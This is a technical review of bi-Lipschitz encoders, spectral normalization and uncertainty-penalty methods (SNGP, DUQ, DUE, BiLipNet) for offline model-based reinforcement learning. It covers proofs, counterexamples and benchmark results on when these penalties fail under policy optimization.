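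SNGP uses spectral normalization to keep $c$ small. A layer $g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b)$, whose activation $\sigma$ has a slope of at most 1, cannot stretch the difference between two inputs by more than the largest singular value of $W$. At every training step, the algorithm estimates that value and, if it exceeds $c$, scales $W$ down so that the value equals $c$. The proof also requires the input and the features to have the same number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues accept that most networks break this requirement, and they aim only to preserve distances approximately.

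Even in the ideal case, the encoder preserves whichever distance the proof uses. In the SNGP papers, $d$ is meant to reflect meaning, such as how similar two sentences are in what they say. But the argument above uses the difference $x - x'$ between input vectors, which for camera images is a difference in pixels. Suppose the wet floor in the warehouse changes 100 of an image's 12,288 numbers by 0.1 each, while repainting changes all of them by 0.1. The wet floor then moves the image a distance of 1, and the new paint moves it about 11. The lower bound therefore guarantees about 11 times as much feature distance for the harmless repainting as for the dangerous wet floor. Liu and colleagues argue that the upper bound keeps features from changing too much in response to meaningless pixel changes, but it limits the response to meaningful changes by the same factor.

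### From feature distance to model error

An uncertainty penalty has to cover the model's error, and giving novel states novel features doesn't guarantee this on its own. We can get that guarantee by combining the encoder's lower bound with the bound on raw distances from Suh and colleagues.

Let $e(x)$ be the model's error at input $x$, and suppose it grows by at most $L_e$ per unit of distance from any training input. Let $x_i$ be the training input whose features are closest to those of $x$, and let $D(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert$. The lower bound gives $\lVert x - x_i \rVert \le D(x)/L_1$, so

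$$e(x) \;\le\; e(x_i) + L_e \lVert x - x_i \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{L_e}{L_1}\, D(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error on the training data. If $e$ is an error in predicted reward, a penalty $\lambda D(x)$ with $\lambda \ge L_e / L_1$ covers all of it except the constant $\varepsilon$. For errors in the dynamics, the weight must also include the factor from MOPO's guarantee.

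The lower bound must hold everywhere the policy can go, because an optimizer can exploit a single region where $L_1$ fails. The error must also grow at a finite rate. That condition is doubtful for robots that touch things, since a tiny difference in position can decide whether a foot hits an obstacle, which makes the true next velocity jump.

If the reward model uses the same encoder, we can see what determines $L_e$. Let the layers after the encoder stretch distances by at most $L_g$, and let the true reward change by at most $L_r$ per unit of distance. The error is the gap between the two, so $L_e \le L_g L_2 + L_r$, and it is enough to have

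$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{L_g L_2 + L_r}{L_1}.$$

The upper bound helps here because a small $L_2$ limits how much the prediction can change away from the data. The ratio $L_2/L_1$, known in the literature as distortion, therefore directly affects the size of the penalty.

$L_r$ is a property of the environment, and nobody knows it in advance. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that $L_e$ is hard to obtain without structural knowledge of the problem. They suggest estimating it from the data, using the slopes $|e(x_i) - e(x_j)| / \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$ between pairs of points. These slopes only measure how the error grows in directions that the data cover. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the data all lie at $y = 0$ and the model fits them perfectly, so every slope and the resulting estimate of $L_e$ are zero, however large the error is elsewhere.

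*Conditional Diffusion Model with OOD Mitigation as High-Dimensional Offline Resource Allocation Planner* (Meng, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the same kind of bound to justify a penalty in a planner for wireless networks. It measures distance on the states themselves, which removes the need for an encoder but leaves the problem of knowing $L_e$.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Close to the training features, a Gaussian process's variance grows with the square of the feature distance $D$, as does the squared distance that Suh and colleagues penalize. An error proportional to $D$ is larger than any such penalty at small enough distances. But if the error is $aD$ and the penalty is $\lambda D^2$, the error exceeds the penalty by at most $a^2/(4\lambda)$. Using the Gaussian process's standard deviation instead can close this gap near the data, because it starts out proportional to $D$, but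 like the variance, it levels off far away.

### How large the penalty weight must be

The two-coordinate example shows what these bounds are worth in practice. The predicted reward rises by 0.5 per unit of $y$, although the true reward falls. Let a bi-Lipschitz encoder produce the features $(x, \alpha y)$, where $\alpha$ is how much of a change in $y$ survives. As long as $x$ stays in its recorded range, the distance to the training features is $\alpha|y|$, and the penalized reward is

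$$\tilde r = x + 0.5y - \lambda\alpha|y|.$$

For positive $y$, this changes by $0.5 - \lambda\alpha$ per unit of $y$. The policy therefore stays at $y = 0$ only if $\lambda\alpha$ exceeds 0.5.

A stack of $L$ residual blocks guarantees $\alpha \ge (1-c)^L$. In the worst case, every block computes $g(x,y) = (0, -cy)$, which cancels as much of $y$ as possible.

| Coefficient $c$ | Blocks | Guaranteed $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ must exceed |
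|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.0625 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.00024 | 2,048 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.001 | 500 |

With three blocks at $c = 0.5$, $\lambda = 5$ is large enough, because $5 \times 0.125 = 0.625$. With a fourth block, the product can fall to about 0.31, in which case the penalized reward rises with $y$ again. With three blocks at $c = 0.9$, $\lambda$ would have to be a hundred times larger.

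As before, keeping the policy at $y = 0$ is easier than covering the error. The error at height $y$ is $0.5y + y^2$, so covering it up to $y = 100$ would take $\lambda\alpha \ge 100.5$.

These are worst-case figures, and a trained network may do much better. A residual block keeps $y$ when the relevant weights in $g$ are zero, whereas cancelling $y$ takes nonzero weights. Weight decay, which encourages a plain network to drop an irrelevant coordinate, should therefore favor keeping it here. But the protection would then depend on how training turns out, and the bound itself guarantees little.

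Setting $\lambda$ from the guarantee can make the penalty far too strong. If $\alpha$ is really 1, the threshold is a weight of 0.5, and a weight of 500 is a thousand times too strong. It also adds a penalty of 500 for every unit that $x$ moves beyond its recorded range, even though the model may be perfectly accurate there. In the ANYmal D experiments, doubling the working weight made the robot stand still.

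We could instead lower $c$ as the network gets deeper. With $c = 1/L$, the guaranteed $\alpha$ stays between 0.25 and 0.37 for any stack of two or more blocks. But each block can then change its input only slightly, and Liu and colleagues warn that overly strict bounds push a network towards copying its input, which hurts its predictions.

### Gradient penalties and invertible networks

The gradient penalty in DUQ is a softer way to encourage the same property. Let $K_k(x)$ be the similarity between an input's features and the centroid of class $k$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add the following term to the training loss, with a weight $w$:

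$$w\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_k K_k(x) \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The two-sided term penalizes gradients that are too small as well as those that are too large. On the two moons dataset, DUQ with this penalty assigned high certainty only to the training data. With a one-sided version, which penalizes only large gradients, areas of high certainty extended beyond the data, much as they did with no penalty.

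It is not clear why the two-sided version works as well as it does. The sum of the similarities is a single number, so its gradient is a single direction, and the penalty ignores every perpendicular direction. If the sum depends only on $x$ and has a slope of 1 at every training point, the penalty is zero even when the encoder discards $y$ completely. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation speculative and say that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

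The penalty also acts only at the inputs where training computes it, so it gives no guarantee about novel states. It also slows training. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty can make deep residual networks unstable to train and that it restricted the model too much on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

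Invertible networks rule out exact collapse, since no two inputs share an output, but they can still come arbitrarily close to it. The function $f(x) = x^3$ is invertible, but it maps 0 and 0.01 to values a millionth apart. Its inverse has to stretch that gap ten thousandfold. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2024) cites earlier findings that common invertible networks have exploding inverses of this kind and can stop being invertible at ordinary numerical precision. A positive $L_1$ prevents this, because the inverse can then stretch distances by at most $1/L_1$.

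### Networks with certified bounds

Stacks of residual blocks with $c < 1$ have such a bound, but getting it through spectral normalization leaves the network less flexible than its stated bounds would allow. Spectral normalization limits each weight matrix separately, and the product of these limits usually overstates how much the matrices can stretch an input together. In 2024, two groups tried to get the same guarantee with less loss of flexibility.

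Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester's network, BiLipNet, uses layers of the form $F(x) = \mu x + H(x)$, where $H$ is itself a small network. They choose the weights of $H$ jointly so that

$$\langle F(x) - F(x'),\; x - x' \rangle \;\ge\; \mu \lVert x - x' \rVert^2.$$

The condition means that when the input moves, the output must move at least $\mu$ times as far in the same direction. The output's total movement is at least as large as its movement in that direction, so $\mu$ is a lower bound on the layer's ratio of output distance to input distance. Between these layers are orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. A formula turns unconstrained parameters into weights that always satisfy the condition, so the network can be trained with ordinary gradient methods and the bounds hold throughout training. The network has about 1.5 times as many parameters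 as a comparable spectrally normalized one.

On two moons, they compared BiLipNet with a three-block SNGP that had the same bounds. At $c = 0.1$, where $L_1$ is 0.73, BiLipNet fully separated the training data from the novel points, but SNGP did not. As they loosened the bounds, BiLipNet's region of certainty fitted the data more closely, while SNGP changed little even at $c = 0.9$. They also trained both on CIFAR images, without a commonly used normalization step that would have invalidated the bounds.

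| Coefficient $c$ | SNGP, CIFAR-10 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-10 | SNGP, CIFAR-100 | BiLipNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 36.9% | 51.0% |
| 0.65 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 26.5% | 54.4% |

Tight bounds barely lower BiLipNet's accuracy but quickly lower SNGP's. Still, 86.7% is well below the roughly 95% that constrained deep kernel models reached on CIFAR-10 in the 2021 experiments described earlier, though the training setups differed. These CIFAR results cover accuracy and calibration, not the detection of novel images, so the evidence that BiLipNet detects novel inputs better comes from the toy dataset.

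Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, control the whole network at once instead of layer by layer. They build a network $F$ that computes a convex function and add the term $\lVert z \rVert^2/(2b)$ to it, which makes it curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The output for an input $x$ is

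$$f(x) = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_z \{\langle z, x \rangle - F(z)\} + L_1 x.$$

At the maximum, $\nabla F(z) = x$. The added curvature makes $\nabla F$ change by at least $1/b$ per unit of $z$, so $z$ changes by at most $b$ per unit of $x$, and the change in $z$ never has a negative inner product with the change in $x$. Adding $L_1 x$ therefore gives bounds of exactly $L_1$ and $L_1 + b$, however deep $F$ is. However, the network must solve a small optimization problem for every input, and it can represent only gradients of convex functions, which excludes a simple rotation.

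Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested how tight the upper bound is by fitting a function with a sudden jump, which a network fits best by being as steep as its bound allows. With an upper bound of 50, their network reached 99.9% of the bound, spectral normalization reached 32.5%, and BiLipNet reached 6.8%. With a bound of 5, BiLipNet reached 98.0%. These results are for the upper bound, but collapse depends on the lower one.

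They then replaced DUQ's encoder and gradient penalty with their network. On the two moons dataset, with bounds of 2 and 6, the new model's region of certainty fitted the data more tightly than the original DUQ's. In a harder test, they trained on pictures of clothing and measured how well the model's uncertainty estimates separated these from other images. The AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 for handwritten digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 for letters in varied fonts.

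They set $L_1$ to zero in the clothing experiment, which removed the guarantee against collapse. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than the lower bound, such as the smoothness limit or the different architecture. Their version of DUQ was also weaker than the original, which scored 0.955 on the same clothing and digits. They tried BiLipNet in DUQ too, but could not find settings that made it competitive.

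Later work has mostly used these guarantees for purposes other than uncertainty penalties. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) uses BiLipNet to plan robot motion. *LOInK* (2026) uses it to find the joint positions that put a robot where it needs to be, relying on the resulting cost function having a single lowest point. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) extends bi-Lipschitz bounds to recurrent models, which map input sequences to output sequences. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) does aim to prevent feature collapse, but it still relies on a residual network with spectral normalization.

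## Does spectral normalization deliver the guarantee in practice?

Spectral normalization does not deliver the guarantee for image encoders. The proof for residual blocks requires each block to have as many outputs as inputs, and the residual branch, the $g(x)$ in $x + g(x)$, to scale distances by a factor below 1. In practice, image networks usually break both conditions. They often still separate novel images from familiar ones, but experiments indicate that this is mostly due to the residual connections. An encoder for a robot's joint positions and velocities can meet the conditions, but doing so makes it somewhat less flexible.

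### Estimating how much a layer stretches

Spectral normalization has to estimate the largest singular value of each weight matrix $W$ at every training step. An exact calculation would be slow, so implementations use power iteration. They keep a vector $v$ of length 1 and update it:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top W v}{\lVert W^\top W v \rVert}, \qquad \hat\sigma = \lVert W v \rVert.$$

Each update increases the share of $v$ in the direction that $W$ stretches most, so $\hat\sigma$ approaches the largest singular value. If $W$ has singular values 2 and 1 and $v$ starts halfway between the two corresponding directions, the estimate is initially 1.58, then 1.96 after one update and 2.00 after two. Because weights change little between training steps, implementations usually reuse $v$ and make only one update per step.

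The estimate can never exceed the true value, so any error lets the layer stretch its input more than the coefficient $c$ allows. With $c = 0.95$ and an estimate that is 10% too low, the layer's real limit is about 1.06. The method that van Amersfoort and colleagues used in 2021 for convolutions with filters larger than one pixel also gives a lower bound on the exact value.

### Plain networks get no lower bound

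Spectral normalization only limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between inputs. The lower bound on those distances comes from the residual connection. The dynamics models and policies used in control are often plain stacks of fully connected layers without residual connections, so normalizing them does not protect against collapse.

Spectral normalization can even shrink distances further. Suppose a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and shrinks another to 0.3 of its length. Normalizing the layer to $c = 1$ divides both factors by 3, which leaves 1 and 0.1. After three such layers, a change in the weak direction keeps 0.001 of its size, compared with 0.027 without normalization. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 27 would restore the old penalty, but the encoder would still scale changes in the first direction by a thousand times as much as changes in the second.

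Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by training VGG-16, a plain image network, on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization. They then used the density of the network's features to detect images of house numbers, which were novel to it. The AUROC was 0.893 without normalization and 0.896 with it. On two other sets of novel images, the AUROC was slightly lower with normalization.

### Coefficients above 1 and batch normalization

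Researchers usually choose the coefficient by how well the network performs, and the best value tends to be above 1. Mukhoti and colleagues used 3 in their digit experiments, after cross-validation. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared design choices for single-network uncertainty estimates. Its best values were 4 for DUE, the constrained deep kernel method from 2021, and 5 for NatPN, which fits a density to the features. According to Smith and colleagues, earlier work, including SNGP, typically used values from 3 to 6.

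The proof gives each block a lower bound of $1 - c$, which is negative at these values and so guarantees nothing. A single branch can then cancel its input completely, as in the earlier example of $g(x) = -x$.

The upper bound also becomes too loose to be useful. The coefficient applies to each layer, so a branch with two layers at $c = 3$ can stretch distances by a factor of 9, and the whole block by a factor of 10. For twelve such blocks, the bound is a factor of a trillion.

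Batch normalization can break the proof even when $c$ is below 1. This common operation rescales each channel of a network (one of the parallel feature maps in a layer) using the channel's mean and variance over the training data. It multiplies differences in channel $i$ by

$$\frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_i}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale. A channel that varies little therefore gets a large multiplier. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found multipliers of up to about 12, and 95% of channels had one above 1. If a branch contains two convolutions at $c = 0.9$ and one batch normalization layer with a multiplier of 12, its limit is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 12 \approx 9.7$.

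SNGP normalizes only the convolutions. DUE also limits the batch normalization layers, which makes its upper bound valid for the whole network, but the lower bound still needs a branch limit below 1. Smith and colleagues found networks hard to train with batch normalization limited in this way, so they moved it from inside the branches to between the blocks. There it can no longer cancel the residual connection, but it can still shrink a channel because spectral normalization sets no minimum for $\gamma_i$.

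### No encoder can reduce dimensions and stay bi-Lipschitz

The DUE encoder maps a 32-by-32-pixel color image, which contains 3,072 numbers, to 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no map from $n$ dimensions to fewer than $n$ can be bi-Lipschitz, so this encoder cannot be bi-Lipschitz however it is trained.

Suppose $f$ is bi-Lipschitz and maps $n$ numbers to $m < n$ features. The upper bound makes $f$ continuous, and the lower bound gives different inputs different features. Adding $n - m$ zeros to the end of every feature vector gives a continuous map from $n$ dimensions to $n$ dimensions that still sends different inputs to different points. By Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem, the outputs of such a map must fill a region with some thickness in every direction. But the added zeros leave the outputs with no thickness in $n - m$ directions, so no such $f$ exists.

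This argument uses only continuity and the absence of collisions, so it shows that every continuous encoder with fewer output dimensions than input dimensions maps some pair of different inputs to exactly the same features.

Another classical result, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, shows how far apart inputs with identical features can be. It implies that on a sphere of any radius around any image, two opposite points have the same features, so colliding inputs can be as far apart as the input space permits. However, neither has to resemble a training image, and both may be noise that no camera would record.

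The theorem also does not settle whether an encoder keeps apart the different images a robot can actually produce. If 20 numbers, such as positions and lighting, determine everything the camera sees, then the possible images form a 20-dimensional surface. An encoder with 640 features has enough room to keep every pair of points on that surface apart, but spectral normalization does not guarantee that it will.

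Low-dimensional control states avoid the problem. The simulated HalfCheetah robot has 17 state values and 6 action values, so an encoder can map these 23 inputs to 200 features without losing any dimensions. The first layer changes the width and has no ordinary residual connection, but padding the input with zeros solves this because it leaves all distances unchanged. Smith and colleagues do the same when their networks add channels. If the later blocks keep a width of 200 and every branch has a limit below 1, the proof applies, though the bound may still be tiny in a deep network.

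### What survives downsampling

Image networks reduce resolution in steps. Smith and colleagues treat each step as an ordinary operation that preserves the resolution, followed by one that discards pixels, for example by keeping every second row and column. A black-and-white checkerboard with one-pixel squares then becomes a solid color, indistinguishable from a plain image. Broad patterns, such as a gradual change from light to dark, survive.

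Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and the fine ones have high frequencies. Smith and colleagues therefore ask whether a residual block preserves the low-frequency part of the difference between two images. Let $H$ be a filter that keeps only low frequencies. Their second theorem gives

$$\lVert H f(x) - H f(x') \rVert \;\ge\; (1 - c)\,\lVert Hx - Hx' \rVert$$

for a block whose branch has a limit of $c < 1$. It also assumes that low frequencies dominate the difference between the images, meaning that no other frequency band of the same width contains more of it. This must hold at the input of every ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero.

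They analyze the branch one operation at a time. A convolution multiplies each frequency by a separate number, so a normalized convolution cannot increase the low-frequency difference. A ReLU mixes frequencies, which they argue can only reduce the amount in the dominant band. The branch then shrinks low-frequency differences, and the residual connection preserves part of them, as in the original proof.

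However, the smearing step treats frequency components as positive amounts. They have signs and can cancel, and a ReLU may remove a part that was cancelling another. The following counterexample, which is not from the literature, uses two images of 2 by 2 pixels with values $(5, 5, 5, -5)$ and $(4, 4, 4, -4.1)$. Negative values are normal inside a network. The difference between the images is $(1, 1, 1, -0.9)$. Its lowest frequency component, the sum of the four values, is 2.1, and the other three each have size 1.9, so the lowest frequency dominates.

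Let the branch be $-0.7$ times the ReLU, which satisfies the limit with $c = 0.7$. The block outputs $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, -5)$ and $(1.2, 1.2, 1.2, -4.1)$. Both average exactly $-0.125$, although the original averages were 2.5 and 1.975. If the network then averages the four pixels into one, the two images have the same feature. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition than the one stated.

Its conclusion may still describe ordinary images. Smith and colleagues tested this by checking, for pairs of images, whether each branch shrank the low-frequency difference. On CIFAR-10, it always did at every layer they checked. Low frequencies dominated only 66% of the input differences, and the result also held without spectral normalization, so neither the stated condition nor normalization explains it. Normalization did matter on MNIST, where the first branch passed the check every time with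 $c = 0.9$ but only about 60% of the time without normalization.

Even a correct version of the theorem would not guarantee that the network preserves fine detail. A network that halves the resolution twice can directly represent only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more, and a thin cable on a warehouse floor consists mostly of finer detail than that. The network may encode the cable in some other way, but only if the training objective favors doing so.

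### The search for collapsed pairs

Smith and colleagues also ran the search described earlier, which changes an image in random steps while trying to hold its features still. They ran it on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different coefficients. In every network, the search moved the image by about 4.47, equivalent to changing each of its 3,072 numbers by 0.08. The table shows how far the features moved and the networks' results on ordinary tests.

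| Coefficient $c$ | Feature movement in the search | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.935 | 0.869 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.941 | 0.897 | 95.8% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.930 | 0.892 | 95.5% |
| No normalization | 0.67 | 0.956 | 0.902 | 95.5% |

With $c = 0.9$, the features moved about a third further than without normalization, so the constraint made collapsed pairs harder to find. Most of this advantage disappeared at the coefficients people use in practice. With $c = 9$, the features moved 0.62, slightly less than without normalization.

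These distances are hard to compare between networks because each network can have its own feature scale. A movement of 0.67 means more if ordinary images are 2 apart than if they are 20 apart. Part of the movement is drift from the search's finite steps, so a finer search should find closer pairs.

When Smith and colleagues restricted the search to low-frequency changes at $c = 0.9$, the features moved only 0.63, compared with 0.90 for high-frequency changes. The low-frequency theorem would suggest the opposite. They attribute the discrepancy to intermediate layers where low frequencies no longer dominate. When they added a filter after every block to remove high frequencies, they could no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features nearly still, but the filters greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

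The networks trained with $c = 0.9$ resisted the search best but were not the best at detecting novel images. On CIFAR-100 images, their AUROC was clearly lower than that of networks trained without normalization. On house numbers, the results varied too much between training runs to tell which was better. A network can do better on one test and worse on the other because random photographs are rarely the ones a search would find.

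### Tests that compare networks with and without the constraint

Mukhoti and colleagues provide the best evidence for spectral normalization. They trained a wide residual network 25 times with it and 25 times without, then scored novelty by feature density.

| Training images | Novel images | AUROC without normalization | AUROC with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.961 | 0.979 |
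| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.781 | 0.831 |

Normalization helped noticeably in two of the five comparisons and did no measurable harm in the others. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably matter more, because the wide residual network does much better than VGG-16 even without normalization. But the two networks also differ in size and accuracy.

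Another of their results suggests that normalization may help for reasons unrelated to distance. They also scored novelty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which does not measure distance from the training data. For the network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, normalization raised the AUROC of this score from 0.774 to 0.854, while the AUROC of the density score did not change. Normalization may act as a general regularizer, a constraint that reduces overfitting.

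Mukhoti and colleagues made two further changes to preserve information. Where a standard residual network lowers the resolution, its residual connection keeps only one pixel from each 2-by-2 patch. They averaged all four instead. They also replaced the ReLU with a version that passes on 1% of each negative value instead of none. Unlike spectral normalization, these changes act directly on shrinking.

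Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the same density method on ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that a standard classifier confidently assigned to the wrong category. This selection made the task much harder. The method's AUROC was only 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one, though it still did better than ensembles of the same networks.

### Removing the residual connections

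Charpentier and colleagues ran the comparison that the 2021 deep kernel experiments lacked. They trained encoders without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. On a toy dataset of two clusters, much like the one described earlier, residual connections alone prevented the collapse. Adding spectral normalization with a large coefficient made little visible difference. They attribute most of the protection to the residual connections.

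On images, the full constraint improved novelty detection in some tests with MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the gains varied across sets of novel images. It did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue scans.

The constraint also made the networks less accurate on altered versions of familiar images, such as colored digits after training on gray ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that preserving color gives the classifier irrelevant information to respond to. A dynamics model could have the same problem in the repainted warehouse. If the encoder must preserve the new color, the layers after it receive features they have never seen and may make wrong predictions where they would otherwise have been right. The penalty would then be justified by an error that the constraint caused.

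They also tried a reconstruction loss, which trains a second network to recover the image from the features. It did not prevent collapse on the toy data, where some encoders still flattened two dimensions to one. It helped slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100. The loss covers only training images, so if every floor in the logs is dry, an encoder can reconstruct every image perfectly without representing wetness.

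Residual connections are not reliable protection either. Charpentier and colleagues trained an ordinary residual network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on several sets of novel images. With DUE, the AUROC was 0.81 for house numbers but 0.48 for photographs of faces, no better than chance. NatPN's density score had an AUROC of 0.29 for faces, so it usually rated a face as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 image. The density estimator may have contributed to these failures as well as the encoder.

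Better training data had a larger effect than the constraint in some of the tests. Starting from an encoder trained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised DUE's average AUROC from 0.82 to 0.90 on a larger residual network.

### Newer encoders

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and mostly use small classifiers and small images. Their AUROCs are a weak guide to current encoders, many of which are transformers trained on far more data. The mathematical objections still apply, and the layer normalization in transformers adds another. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Both $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(100, 200, 300)$ become $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$, so layer normalization by itself puts no positive lower bound on the ratio of output distance to input distance. A residual connection around it can preserve the scale, but the scale is lost where the network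 normalizes its main path.

A result from Charpentier and colleagues fits this explanation. They multiplied the pixel values of house-number images by 255, which puts them extremely far from any training image. NatPN detected all of these images with three convolutional encoders. With Swin, a transformer, its AUROC was 0.933, although Swin did better than the convolutional encoders on most of the normal test sets.

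### Detecting novelty and detecting errors

An uncertainty penalty has to be large where the model is wrong, and novelty detection does not test this. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested it more directly in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They made familiar images gradually less familiar, for example by adding noise or blur, and measured how well each uncertainty score separated the model's wrong predictions from its correct ones. Their measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a random correct one.

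They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained these networks on midday scenes in a driving simulator, then lowered the sun and added rain. Of the methods in the table, only DDU and SNGP use spectral normalization.

| Uncertainty score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
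| DDU (density of features) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |
| SNGP (Gaussian process head) | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |

DDU did worse than an ordinary network's entropy in all three tests, despite its strong results at detecting house numbers. SNGP did better than the entropy on the corrupted photographs and about the same in the driving test. Postels and colleagues point out that SNGP's score also takes the prediction into account, while DDU's depends only on where the features lie. Their CIFAR-10 networks were about 88% accurate, compared with 95% for those of Mukhoti and colleagues, so the training setups were not equivalent.

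They also varied the strength of the constraint and found that a stronger one did not reliably make the uncertainty better at identifying errors. They suspect that the distance between pixel values, which spectral normalization is supposed to preserve, means little for images.

Gradual shift is probably closer to policy training than a sudden change from animals to house numbers, because a policy changes in small steps and its states drift away from the data. On the driving images, DDU's uncertainty was on average slightly lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones. If a score like that were the penalty, a larger $\lambda$ would push a policy towards the model's errors. Anyone who builds a penalty from normalized image features should therefore check that penalty against prediction errors under gradual shift, since a high AUROC for detecting novel inputs can hide this failure.

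## Do the constraints hold when states are chosen by an optimizer?

A proven lower bound on feature distances holds at every input, including those an optimizer selects. Most image encoders have no such bound because they reduce the number of dimensions, and their scores on fixed test sets are a poor guide to how they would perform on the states a policy would pick. Even with the bound, a penalty can fail because it may stop growing far from the data, or because the distance the encoder preserves may not reflect the consequences of a change. None of the policy experiments described earlier used a distance-preserving encoder, so the evidence comes from optimized images and worked examples.

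### Average-case tests and worst-case searches

An AUROC compares random novel inputs with random familiar ones, so it weights failures by how often they occur. Suppose a penalty works perfectly on 99% of the novel states a policy can reach, but the other 1% score like familiar states. The AUROC is 0.995. If training samples 500 of the reachable novel states independently, the probability that it finds at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%.

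| Novel states that score as familiar | AUROC | Chance of finding one in 500 states | Chance of finding one in 50,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 39.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.99995 | 4.9% | 99.3% |

If failures become a hundred times rarer, a search a hundred times longer is just as likely to find one. Five hundred rollouts of 100 steps, the length used in the ANYmal D study, reach 50,000 states.

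States in the same rollout resemble each other, so 500 steps of a real search cover less of the state space than 500 independent draws. A collapsed state also attracts the policy only if its predicted reward is high. If that is true of one collapsed state in ten, a failure rate of 1% is effectively 0.1%. But an optimizer searches for high predicted reward, so it can reach failures that random testing would never find.

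*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that must decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The classifier measures the point's distance from the center but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It is right almost every time on ordinary test data, but changing only the ignored coordinates can move any point on the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer.

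The chance that this classifier gets a uniformly drawn point on the outer sphere wrong is far below one in a trillion, so no realistic test set would contain a misclassified outer point. But a change of about 0.7 in the ten ignored coordinates of a typical inner point is enough to produce one.

The theoretical argument for SNGP also averages the loss over all inputs, though Liu and colleagues assume the worst possible label at each novel input. In the earlier ten-class example, a model that is confidently wrong on 1% of novel inputs and uniform on the rest has an average loss of 0.909 on them, barely worse than the best possible 0.9. If a policy visits only that 1%, the model's loss is 1.79 on every input the policy visits.

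The usual goal of these methods is still to detect novel inputs. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents DUQ, DDU, DUE and SNGP as ways to do this with a single pass through one network.

### Evidence from optimized images

The most direct tests of uncertainty estimates under optimization come from image classifiers. Researchers alter images to mislead a classifier or its uncertainty estimate, while limiting how much any pixel may change. The limits below are in steps on a 0-to-255 brightness scale, so a change of 8 is hard to see.

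Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 images as novel inputs. Small optimized changes to the novel images quickly made DUQ's uncertainty less useful for deciding which predictions to reject, but larger changes did not make it fail completely. Ledda and colleagues suggest that DUQ may give novel images enough initial uncertainty that the altered images rarely get very close to a class centroid. Several other methods failed completely when the size of the changes was limited to 8, rejecting familiar images before novel ones. The paper ranks ensembles as the least robust method tested.

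This is weak evidence that a distance constraint helps. The original DUQ includes a gradient penalty, but the paper does not state whether this version used it. The search against DUQ also ran for only 10 steps, compared with 150 for the other methods. At the reported step size, 10 steps can change a pixel by at most about 2.6 brightness levels, roughly a third of the largest limit. DUQ may have held up at the larger limits only because the search never reached them.

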